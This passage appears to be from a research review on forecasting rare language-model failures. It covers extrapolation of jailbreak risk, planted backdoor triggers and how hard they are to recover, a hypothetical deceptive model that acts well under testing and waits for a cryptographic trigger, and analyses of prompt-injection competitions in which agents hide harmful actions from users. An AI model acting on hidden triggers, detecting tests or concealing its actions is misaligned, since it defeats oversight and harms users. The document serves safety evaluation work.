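The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the largest draw follows one of three families of distributions, and one of these, the Gumbel family, has a tail that falls exponentially. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel tail partly by analogy with training. They reason that searching through more prompts resembles further optimization, and in training a model's error falls as a power of the computation used. This analogy cannot establish the shape of the tail, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

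### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts that tried to draw out the information. The researchers made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked the worst-query forecasts against separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because a model can compute either without generating answers.

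They also tested *misaligned choices*. They wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model to set it up as, for example, a sales or medical assistant. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions with two options, such as whether to resist a temporary shutdown. The elicitation probability was the chance that it chose to seek power, preserve itself, or move its weights or important information elsewhere.

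As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, not just the top ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through ten scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful information, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
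| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line did better than the bell curve in every row, most clearly for behaviour frequency, where a small error in the tail has a large effect. Its forecasts were still rough, since an average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts for harmful information fell within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The line's forecast was too low 34% of the time, and the bell curve's 72%.

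The errors for misaligned choices are small partly because the model often gave the misaligned option a substantial probability, which leaves less room to be wrong by a large factor. When no system prompt in the test set reached 50%, the line's average error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the bell curve. The two methods did about equally well on scores that combined ten questions.

A smaller experiment came closer to real use. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing the key word. When no test prompt produced the key word in at least 50% of its answers but a later prompt did, the forecast was above 50% three quarters of the time. All these experiments drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, and no deployment was more than about a thousand times the size of its test.

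### A small share of prompts can still be hundreds of prompts

Jones and colleagues remark that the risk often comes mainly from the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. They also find that the aggregate risk can be high even when no prompt has a high elicitation probability. The line in the worked example is consistent with both.

If that line also describes the less risky prompts, the average elicitation probability is about $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$. Among a million prompts, the riskiest 1,000 account for about 91% of the expected failures, the riskiest 100 for about 63% and the riskiest ten for about 28%, so a developer who blocked the riskiest ten would still leave more than two thirds of the risk. Even the riskiest prompt elicits a failure only about 6.5% of the time, but the chance of at least one failure across the million prompts is about 74%.

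Whether those 1,000 prompts form one route depends on what they have in common. If most of them use the same trick, a single fix might work against them. Jones and colleagues did not group their riskiest prompts by tactic or mechanism, so their results show how unevenly the risk is spread over the prompts but not how many routes there are. For each substance, a single model wrote nearly all the prompts from a single set of instructions. The prompts were probably more alike than those of real users, and a smooth curve is easier to extrapolate when the prompts are similar.

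### Asking again and rewording the question

The experiment by Angell and colleagues on 313 plainly harmful requests suggests that low elicitation probabilities are widespread. Repeated sampling raised the share of requests with a harmful answer for all five models, not just Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model | Top-ranked tokens only | At least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
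| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column does not give failure rates. A request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. The experiment shows that most of these requests can get a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, but they may differ enormously in how often they do.

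Wording makes a large difference too. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often differed by several orders of magnitude between wordings. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate was $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite. If all 26 wordings were equally common, the average would be at least 1.1%, more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original.

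Choosing the highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to exaggerate the effect, but plain sampling confirmed that the worst rewrites were riskier than the original wordings. On a subset of 100 requests, 100 samples from Llama-3.1-8B produced a harmful answer for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewrites. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%. A test that uses one wording per request can therefore miss most of a request's risk. Grouping failures by exact text would make a single rewrite look like the dominant route, even though it makes the same request as the other wordings.

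### One altered model for every request

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with an unsafe version of the target model as the proposal. To make this version, they find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing and partly remove it. They can also blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They use a trial on 10% of the requests to choose how strongly to apply each change, then use the same settings for every request.

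With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 plain samples. Across their tests, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with plain sampling. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$.

A single proposal per model thus reached most of the harmful answers that plain sampling could find. If different requests had led to harm in ways that weakening refusal does not make more likely, many of the estimates would have been much too low. The result is some evidence for one dominant route when failures are grouped by how the model comes to comply. But this grouping is very coarse, because the judge gives a high score only to answers that help with the request, so every harmful answer is a case of not refusing, whatever the reason. Missing a route with half the probability would also shift an estimate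 by only a factor of two, which is hard to notice in a comparison that covers several orders of magnitude.

The check also covers only fairly common failures. At a probability of $10^{-4}$, 10,000 plain samples contain one harmful answer on average. Angell and colleagues excluded every request for which they found none, which removed 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. The exclusion also distorts the comparison near this limit. If the true probability is $10^{-5}$, about nine in ten runs of 10,000 samples contain no harmful answer and are excluded, and the estimate from each of the rest is at least ten times too high.

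Some published estimates are far below this limit. For example, the estimate for Phi-4 on a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender is $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$. If the altered model had missed a route with probability $10^{-6}$, the true value would be 200,000 times the estimate, and 10,000 plain samples would still contain no harmful output 99% of the time. So the estimates for risky rewrites are much better supported than the tiny ones for some original wordings, which makes the largest reported ratios between the two uncertain.

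Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to predict the worst elicitation probability among unseen prompts. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to the test set and treated the rest as the deployment. The prediction was close to the actual result. However, each request had 25 rewrites, so the chance that none of them landed in the test set was only about 1 in 7,500. The researchers were therefore predicting the risk of new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the risk of requests unlike any in the test.

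### A kind of prompt that the test never contained

Suppose a model fails half the time on one prompt in 20,000, perhaps because those prompts use an unusual format. On every other prompt, it fails once in a million times. A test of 1,000 prompts contains none of the unusual ones with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000} \approx 95\%.$$

The tester then measures an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ for every prompt tested and expects one failure in a million uses. But a million uses include about 50 of the unusual prompts, which produce about 25 failures, and all the other prompts produce about one more. The total is about 26 times the forecast. The unusual prompts cause 96% of the failures, so the effective number of routes is about 1.08, but the test results did not show that one route dominates.

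Sampling more answers to the same 1,000 prompts would not help, because the test already measures their elicitation probabilities accurately. The tester instead needs about 60,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one unusual prompt. A set of 200,000 would include ten on average, roughly the number needed for a line through the top ten scores to describe them. If a 1,000-prompt test happens to include exactly one, the line errs in the other direction and puts the share of prompts that fail at least 40% of the time at about 1 in 860, more than 20 times the true share.

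In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts belongs to a risky kind, the chance that a test of $m$ prompts contains none of them while a deployment of $n$ prompts contains at least one is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\,\big[1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n\big].$$

This is high whenever the kind is much rarer than one in $m$ and much more common than one in $n$. With 1,000 test prompts and a billion uses, a kind of prompt could go unnoticed across about six orders of magnitude of rarity.

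In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) use this formula to analyze the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, and they identify two assumptions. The tail must stay straight all the way to deployment scale, and the test set must include the kinds of prompt that will have the highest scores in deployment. Extrapolation can therefore predict higher scores from routes represented in the test, but not from routes missing from it. They point out that a more flexible curve, such as a generalized Pareto distribution, does not solve this. It can fit tails that are heavier or lighter than exponential, but it still uses only the test scores.

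They also built a case in which a risky kind of prompt is usually missing from the test. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters holds a secret password, and each prompt tries to extract it. Most prompts use ordinary jailbreak templates, but 0.32% end in a string that an algorithm optimized to break this particular model. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. The typical forecast error (root mean square) was about 1.8 powers of ten. When the researchers put only the mildest family of prompts in the test and only the other families in the deployment, the error rose to about 3.7 powers of ten, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

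### Forecasts on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum then used real user prompts from conversations marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the line through ten scores under-predicted the worst elicitation probability at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the median forecast was 5 to 246 times too low, with no clear trend as models got larger.

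These figures show the method at its weakest, because the tests had only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used, and each figure comes from the deployment size where that model's forecast did worst. On a closely related score from the same collection, with deployments ten times the size of the test, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, about right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. The low forecasts also don't prove that the test was missing a kind of prompt, because a tail that bends upwards would make forecasts too low even if the test included every kind.

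Part of the error comes from the method. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that, even if the tail is perfectly straight, a line through the top ten scores is too high on average. For a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast matches the worst score expected in a deployment 4.6 times larger than that. This bias probably explains part of the overestimation that Jones and colleagues observed, which also grew with the length of the forecast. The bias gives a tester some safety margin, but far too little to make up for a missing kind of prompt like the one in the example.

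Testing cannot show how a model handles kinds of prompts missing from the test set, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But the training needs examples of the rare prompts, so a developer could not use it directly against a kind of prompt that nobody has found.

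### The shape of the tail

Even when no kind of prompt is missing from the sample, ten scores are weak evidence of whether the tail is straight. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) studies the *tail index*, which is zero for an exponential tail, positive for a heavier one and negative for one with an upper limit. When the true index is near zero, the standard error of an estimate from $k$ extreme scores is roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$. With ten scores, that is about 0.3, too large to distinguish an exponential tail from a moderately heavy one. To detect a difference of 0.1 between two models reliably, a tester needs about 1,570 extreme scores from each.

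In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input appeared to raise its tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou also scored answers from four models with a toxicity classifier whose output runs from 0 to 1. Scores clustered near 1, which falsely made the tails look very heavy. On the *logit* scale, which replaces each score $p$ with $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, the estimated tail indices were close to zero, between −0.18 and 0.

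Jones and colleagues assume an index near zero, so Zhou's result gives them some support. But the result concerns the toxicity of single answers, not elicitation probabilities, and it uses the logit instead of the score $\psi$. The two scales nearly agree for probabilities close to 1 but differ greatly for small ones. In the earlier worked example, $Q(100)$ was $10^{-6}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ was $10^{-4}$. Extending a straight line through those two points puts $Q(100{,}000)$ at 1.7% if the line is drawn in $\psi$ and at 50% if it is drawn in the logit.

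## Models with planted or hidden triggers

Researchers can plant rare failures in a model by training it to misbehave when its input contains a chosen word or phrase, the trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. Such a model has a *backdoor*, or *trojan*. Testers know how many triggers it has, so they can measure what share of them a search method finds, which is impossible with failures that arise by accident. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* recommends trojans in image classifiers as a basic check on search tools for this reason, but warns that real bugs will not all resemble them.

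### A thousand planted triggers, none recovered

The largest test of this kind was the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two language models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each trigger made the model produce one of 100 harmful outputs, such as a command that damages a computer, and each output had ten triggers. One trigger was an ordinary-looking sentence about investing money. Entrants received the models, the full list of outputs and the triggers for 20 of the outputs. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80.

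Half of an entrant's score in the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition measured how reliably the submitted strings produced the harmful outputs. The other half, *recall*, measured how much each planted trigger overlapped with the closest submitted string, averaged over all the triggers. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, report that their team produced all of the harmful outputs and won the track for the smaller model. But no entrant identified the planted triggers. The best recall was 17%, and random inputs score 14–16% because they share some word fragments with the triggers by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that the gap between producing the outputs and recovering the triggers will grow with model size.

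The entrants found many working triggers that nobody had planted. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that dropped strings too similar to one another, then submitted 20 for each of the 80 outputs, or 1,600 in total. The winning method scored 98.7% for producing the outputs. Straznickas and colleagues needed an average of 17 seconds on one graphics processor to force an output.

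Many of the planted triggers were less effective than similar strings. The winning team's search repeatedly swaps single tokens, using gradients to choose which swaps to try, and keeps changes that make the harmful output more probable. When Straznickas and colleagues started this search at a planted trigger in the smaller model, it stayed there only about a third of the time and otherwise moved to a string that made the output more probable.

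This search maximises a string's elicitation probability and does not account for how likely anyone is to type it, although the most likely failure in use depends on both. Suppose the planted trigger is a sentence of 12 tokens, each with a probability of 1/20 in ordinary English given the ones before it. The whole sentence then has a probability of $20^{-12}$, or about $2.4 \times 10^{-16}$. Suppose also that one input in a million is a random string of 12 tokens. If more than about one in 4 billion of these random strings works, the unplanted triggers will together cause more failures than the planted sentence. The competition does not show whether that many work, because a search can find a working string quickly even if such strings are extremely rare.

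### Five models with one trigger each

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition whose organisers planted a single trigger in each of five copies of Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding the trigger to any harmful request made the model comply. Each of the 12 teams could submit one string per model. The organisers scored the strings by using a second model to rate the safety of the resulting answers. Lower scores meant more harmful answers.

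The count of working strings below is based on their score tables. It includes a string if it moved a model's average score at least halfway from its value with no trigger to its value with the planted trigger.

| Model | Score with no trigger | Score with planted trigger | Strings scored | Strings that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | 11 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | 12 | 7 |
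| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | 11 | 7 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | 12 | 2 |

Of the 27 working strings, one matched the planted trigger exactly and one lacked only its final exclamation mark. The other 25 were different strings, though some contained fragments of the planted trigger. Rando and colleagues write that only one submitted string had a stronger effect than the planted trigger, but their table shows two, both for the fourth model. The stronger of the two shared no token with the planted trigger.

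In the organisers' own trial, five random strings also moved the fourth model's average score about 30% of the way towards the planted trigger's score, but the second model's only 2%. Models that went through nearly the same training may therefore differ a good deal in how many unplanted triggers they have.

The entrants' success in getting close to some planted triggers also depended on having five models. The two best teams compared the models with one another to see which tokens the training had changed most, which a tester with a single suspect model could not do.

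It is unclear how many of the unplanted triggers in either competition exist at least partly because other triggers were planted. In another track of the 2023 challenge, Straznickas and colleagues used the same kind of search on an ordinary safety-trained Llama-2 and also found strings that made it misbehave. Running the search on an otherwise identical model with no planted trigger would show how many such strings exist without planting.

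### Several triggers in one model

Triggers planted in the same model do not seem to weaken each other. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues trained three small language models to classify texts, for example as positive or negative reviews, and planted names that made the models give the wrong label. In Llama 3.2-3B, the three names worked 88%, 90% and 91% of the time when planted together, and 89%, 90% and 92% when planted in separate copies of the model. A name the researchers had not planted produced the wrong label about 20% of the time.

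Three equally strong triggers may not be equally likely routes to failure. If one of the names appears in one review in 1,000 and each of the other two appears in one in 100,000, the first accounts for 98% of the triggered errors, and the effective number of routes is about 1.04.

The most common route to failure may also be one that nobody planted. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues planted only "James Bond" as a trigger, the full name worked 87% of the time and "James" alone 43%. If the full name appeared in one review in 1,000, and "James" without "Bond" in one in 100, then "James" alone would cause about 230 extra errors per 100,000 reviews and the full name about 67. These figures subtract the 20% error rate that occurs anyway.

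Triggers can also reinforce each other. When the researchers planted "James Bond" with two names that the model represents similarly, "James" alone worked 71% of the time. With two less similar names, that fell to 43%, the same as when "James Bond" was the only trigger. The three similar names are separate routes if grouped by wording, but they partly merge if grouped by how the model represents them. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also finds that words other than the planted trigger can elicit harmful answers from models with a backdoor.

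#### Removing one trigger at a time

A developer who finds one trigger needs to know whether removing it leaves the others in place. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied six models, each with up to eight triggers of three uncommon words each. Two triggers switched the model's language to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two changed its capitalization, and two made it write a fixed sentence. The researchers removed one trigger at a time by training the model on texts in which normal writing followed that trigger.

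In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German trigger or either of the triggers for capital letters also disabled the French one. In at least one case, removing a fixed-sentence trigger had almost no effect on the French one. The fixed-sentence triggers kept working nearly all the time when the researchers removed other kinds of triggers. Further training on ordinary text without triggers disabled none of them, so the models had not lost triggers just because they were trained further.

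To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changes the activity of each internal component. Let $d_b(\ell)$ be the average change in component $\ell$ caused by removing trigger $b$, and $d_{b'}(\ell)$ the change caused by removing another trigger $b'$, both measured on texts that contain $b$. The distance between the two removals is

$$\sum_{\ell} \big|\,d_{b'}(\ell) - d_b(\ell)\,\big|.$$

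When this distance was small, removing $b'$ usually also disabled $b$. The average rank correlation between the distance and the remaining strength of $b$ was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the four Llama and Qwen models. Trigger $b$ tended to keep its full strength at larger distances and lose it abruptly below some threshold.

For a developer, it is probably most useful to count triggers that the same repair removes as one route, which gives fewer than eight routes here. But these groups overlap, because removing a fixed-sentence trigger weakened some triggers of other kinds, while removing those had little effect on the fixed-sentence triggers. The number of repairs a developer needs can therefore depend on which trigger they find first.

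All the triggers were also sequences of three rare words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore such sequences in general, in which case triggers of different lengths or forms might still work. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that repairing one ordinary failure will repair others.

### Newer attempts to reconstruct triggers

Methods for finding a single trigger have improved unevenly since the competitions. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports that detectors scored below 0.6 in a language-model round held in October 2024, when guessing would score 0.5. The detectors only had to decide whether a model had a backdoor, not identify the trigger.

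Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a suspect model's weights with those of the model it came from and of several harmless variants, without running the suspect model. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the method's top candidate from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens was part of the trigger. Khilar also cites a Microsoft scanner that detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors and raised no false alarms. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the same scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models on a harder task, in which the trigger made models write insecure code.

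How often a trigger can be reconstructed depends heavily on the type of trigger. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares two reconstruction methods on four models. Both recovered the trigger "seriously" in every run. For "Tell me seriously", the first method succeeded in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and the data, and the second in 7 to 19. For "Briefly", the first succeeded in 14 to 19 of 20 runs and the second in none.

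A trigger defined by meaning rather than by fixed wording is even harder to find. Microsoft's scanner relies on the suspect model reproducing pieces of the examples that planted the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this idea on a model that reacts to users who seem obsessed with a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor. It was a question about a Harry Potter title, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

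These figures count models or repeated runs, so they do not show how many of one model's triggers a method would find. A method that recovers a trigger in 14 out of 14 models might still report only the strongest trigger in a model that has ten. The 2023 challenge measured recall within a single model, and the result was close to chance. Exact recall may also be the wrong measure. Khilar suspects that planting a trigger also makes close variants of it effective, which would leave "the" trigger poorly defined.

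### How far planted triggers resemble ordinary failures

Researchers can use models with planted triggers to test whether a search finds routes that are known to exist. These models can't show how many routes to failure ordinary training leaves, because the experimenter decides how many triggers to plant. Even as tests of a search they are unusual, because a planted trigger typically works most of the time and depends on a phrase repeated in many training examples. By contrast, many of the plainly harmful requests that Angell and colleagues studied had very low elicitation probabilities, with no special phrase to find.

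Evidence from inside the models is mixed on whether planted triggers work like accidental failures. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied triggers that switch a model's output to another language. It identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that matter most for processing the trigger, and the ten that matter most for choosing the output language. About three to six heads were on both lists, depending on model size. This suggests that a planted trigger partly uses mechanisms the model already has, as an accidental failure would have to. But *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) finds that in one such model, the trigger's signal travels through the middle layers separately from the model's normal representation of language. Tools that identify the language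 from those layers still classify the text as English.

The unplanted triggers are probably a better model of ordinary failures than the planted ones, since nobody intended them. There were many, and in the 2023 challenge they were different enough to pass a similarity filter, which counts against the idea that a model fails on only one kind of input. They provide little evidence about whether one route dominates, because the entrants did not measure how often such strings would arise or whether they worked by the same internal mechanism.

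### A trigger that gives a search nothing to follow

People planted all of these triggers, but the Alignment Research Center worries about a model that develops one on its own. Such a model would behave well whenever it appeared to be being tested and cause harm when it detected a real opportunity. Hilton's model that waits for 2032 is an example.

Gradient searches and multilevel splitting both depend on partial progress, and a model that behaves normally until every condition holds provides none. A tester might change the dates in a set of news articles to 2032 but leave other details that do not fit, so the model would detect the test. Hilton takes the extreme case from cryptography. A computer can quickly turn any text into a scrambled string of bits called a *hash*, but there is no known fast way to find a text whose hash begins with many zeros. If a trigger required 60 zeros, about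 one text in $10^{18}$ would qualify, and finding a near miss would not help the tester find a text that did.

The network must still contain the check somewhere, and the Center hopes that its structural estimates could detect it. These estimates require only a distribution of inputs on which the trigger has some chance of occurring. Hilton suggests randomising the details that a tester cannot get right, such as the president's name. Suppose the harmful behaviour requires three internal checks for the year to pass, and each passes on one in 1,000 of these randomised documents. If the checks are independent, the estimated probability of the behaviour is one in a billion. In a sample of 10,000 documents, each check would pass about ten times, but there would almost certainly be no failure.

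The Center gives a simpler illustration of how to estimate a failure probability reasonably without having found a failure. Suppose a function has $N$ possible inputs. It has a 50% chance of never failing and a 50% chance of failing on exactly one input, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A sensible estimate of its failure probability is $1/(2N)$. A method that returns zero until it finds a failing input will never give this estimate.

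Even rough estimates could be useful. A model that is pretending to be safe will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. If it does so once in 10 million tests, a trial of 10,000 will almost certainly miss it. But the Center argues that harmful actions are too complex for a safe model to take by accident, so the pretending model should fail much more often than a safe one. An estimate that is wrong by a large factor might still distinguish them.

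#### Why the estimate may be out of reach

The multiplication in the example is accurate only if the three checks are independent. If they tend to pass on the same documents, all three might pass on one document in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the estimate, yet a sample of 10,000 documents would contain no such document about 90% of the time. The correlation may come from how the documents are produced, in which case no analysis of the network can find it.

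The Center responds by aiming for estimates that use all the information available to the model or to the process that trained it. A model that deliberately waits for an opportunity must have some way of recognising it, and an estimator could use that. This helps less with accidental failures, because there is no particular reason for a model to represent how often some odd combination of words will make it misbehave. A long answer can also drift into a threat through countless different stories, and an estimator would have to account for all the ones that matter. If the model can search the internet while it writes, the estimate also depends on what it finds.

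The Center also concedes that its simplest methods are flawed, because they summarise the activity in each layer of the network before moving on to the next and so discard information about how the network computed that activity. Suppose a network computes a complicated yes-or-no property of its input in one layer and again in the next, and fails if the two answers agree. This network always fails, but the layer-by-layer method treats the answers as two independent coin tosses and estimates the probability of failure at one half. Accurate estimates for every possible network are almost certainly infeasible, because the general problem is at least as hard as a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

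A model that chooses its own trigger can make its failures harder to detect. It might fail only when the input contains the prime factors of one particular 2,048-bit number, which are easy to check but far too hard for today's computers to find. If the test inputs contained random guesses at the factors, the trigger would have a probability below $10^{-300}$. Even a perfect estimate of the risk on those inputs would be negligible, and training the model to lower the estimate further would probably leave the trigger intact.

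Hilton's partial reply is that a tester may be able to describe a distribution, such as "texts whose hash begins with a long run of zeros", without being able to sample from it, and an estimator might be able to use the description. The same could apply to texts that contain the correct prime factors. But the tester would have to think of the right condition first. If the model has information about a future input that the testers lack, the Center accepts that they would also have to extract it from the model. The Center has worked separately on this problem, which it calls *eliciting latent knowledge*, and has not solved it.

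## Records of jailbreaks, red-team exercises and agent misbehaviour

Competitions, audits and incident lists contain thousands of failures that nobody planted. Some of these records list the failures in groups, so the largest group's share can be calculated. That share reflects the process that produced the record, such as attackers competing for prizes, and failures in ordinary use may fall into the groups in quite different proportions.

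### Twenty-seven tactics or a thousand

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, language models that can use tools such as email or a command line. The attackers used *indirect prompt injection*, hiding instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer concealed this from the user.

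To group the attacks, Dziemian and colleagues had a language model describe the tactics in each submission, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. A clustering algorithm sorted these into nearly 1,000 clusters, which a second model and the researchers merged into 27 tactics. The algorithm's user chooses the number of clusters, so the figure of nearly 1,000 doesn't show how many distinct tactics are in the data.

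An average attempt used four of the 27 tactics. Dziemian and colleagues give the number of attempts and the success rate for each tactic, and multiplying the two gives a rough number of successes. By this estimate, the most common tactic appears in about 56% of all successes, and four others each appear in between 34% and 44%. These percentages add up to far more than 100% because most successful attacks combine several tactics, so the 56% doesn't mean that one tactic caused half of the failures.

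Grouping attacks by wording gives a very different result. The researchers also looked for clusters of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest had 63 attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, but it made up at most 2.4% of the attacks they compared. They would not have counted a bigger cluster that worked in only one or two scenarios.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, classifies attacks on chatbots at three levels, with 4 families, 8 categories and 17 mechanisms. The benchmark includes at least one attack from every category but does not include every mechanism, so whether its coverage is complete depends on the level one counts.

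### The largest group is often the one attackers tried most

Suppose attackers use tactic $i$ in a share $a_i$ of their attempts, and it succeeds with probability $r_i$. If each attempt uses one tactic, the tactic's share of the recorded successes is

$$\frac{a_i r_i}{a_1 r_1 + \dots + a_K r_K}.$$

For ordinary use, $a_i$ would instead be the frequency with which such inputs arrive from customers.

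In the Gray Swan competition, a tactic's share of the successes depended much more on how often attackers used it than on its success rate. Of the 27 tactics, 24 had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. The tactic with the highest success rate appeared in about 7% of the successes, because attackers used it in relatively few attempts. The most common tactic had a success rate of 3.5%, close to the average, but appeared in more than half of the successes because attackers used it in about half of their attempts.

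A smaller exercise shows the same effect. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) asked 48 master's students to attack Minerva, an Italian model with 7 billion parameters. The students produced 1,364 dialogues, and 185 succeeded. The researchers labelled the dialogues by hand with seven families of tactics and two other categories, one for ready-made automatic attacks and one for dialogues that used no tactic.

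Role-play and fiction, the largest category, appeared in 105 successes (57%), but also in 51% of all dialogues. Many dialogues had more than one label, and this category made up 32% of the labels on successful dialogues. If the students had used each of the nine categories equally often and the success rates had stayed the same, its share would have been about 12%. Automatic attacks, which the students used only 51 times, would have been the largest category, with about 19%.

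The 57% is also only an upper limit on how much a fix could reduce successful attacks. If the developer blocked role-play and fiction completely, and every attack that used them failed, 80 of the 185 successes would remain. But many of the 105 blocked dialogues also used other tactics, and some might have worked without role-play or fiction. The reduction could therefore be anywhere from zero to 57%, even if no student tried anything new.

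Collections that researchers assemble by hand can have almost any mix of attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) selected 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, government red teams and published research. In 19 of them (68%), the requests and answers were in some form of cipher. In the Italian exercise, encoding and obfuscation of any kind appeared in only 7% of the successes. The attackers were experts in one case and students in the other, and they faced very different safeguards. The researchers also chose the 28 to cover a broad range of realistic attacks, not to reflect how often each occurs.

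The labels may be unreliable. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to identify the tactics in 91 of the successful dialogues, without showing it the model's final answer. On average, it found 22% of the tactic families that the human annotators had identified, or 26% when the researchers gave it their classification scheme. Dziemian and colleagues used language models for much of their labelling. They checked the final list of tactics by hand, but a different labeller might have divided the attacks among those tactics in quite different proportions.

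### A few attackers produce most of the record

A few people with a favourite tactic can make that tactic look dominant. The 50 most active participants in the Gray Swan competition, about a tenth of the total, made roughly 88% of the attempts and had a similar share of the successes. Competition totals on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* list 4,508 attackers, of whom 1,179 succeeded at least once. Those 1,179 had 157,308 successes, an average of 133 each.

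The clusters of nearly identical attacks rank differently by number of attacks than by number of attackers. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest cluster. The next three clusters Dziemian and colleagues list had 11, 18 and 6 attacks, and each cluster came from a single person. The fifth had 19 attacks from nine people, so it had less than a third as many attacks as the largest cluster but nine times as many attackers.

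Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicate attacks against the same model in the same scenario, but an attack with one word changed still counts as a new entry. When a broadly effective template appeared, successes against two of the models rose sharply as people reused it, so the number of successes after that point partly measures how quickly attackers copied the template.

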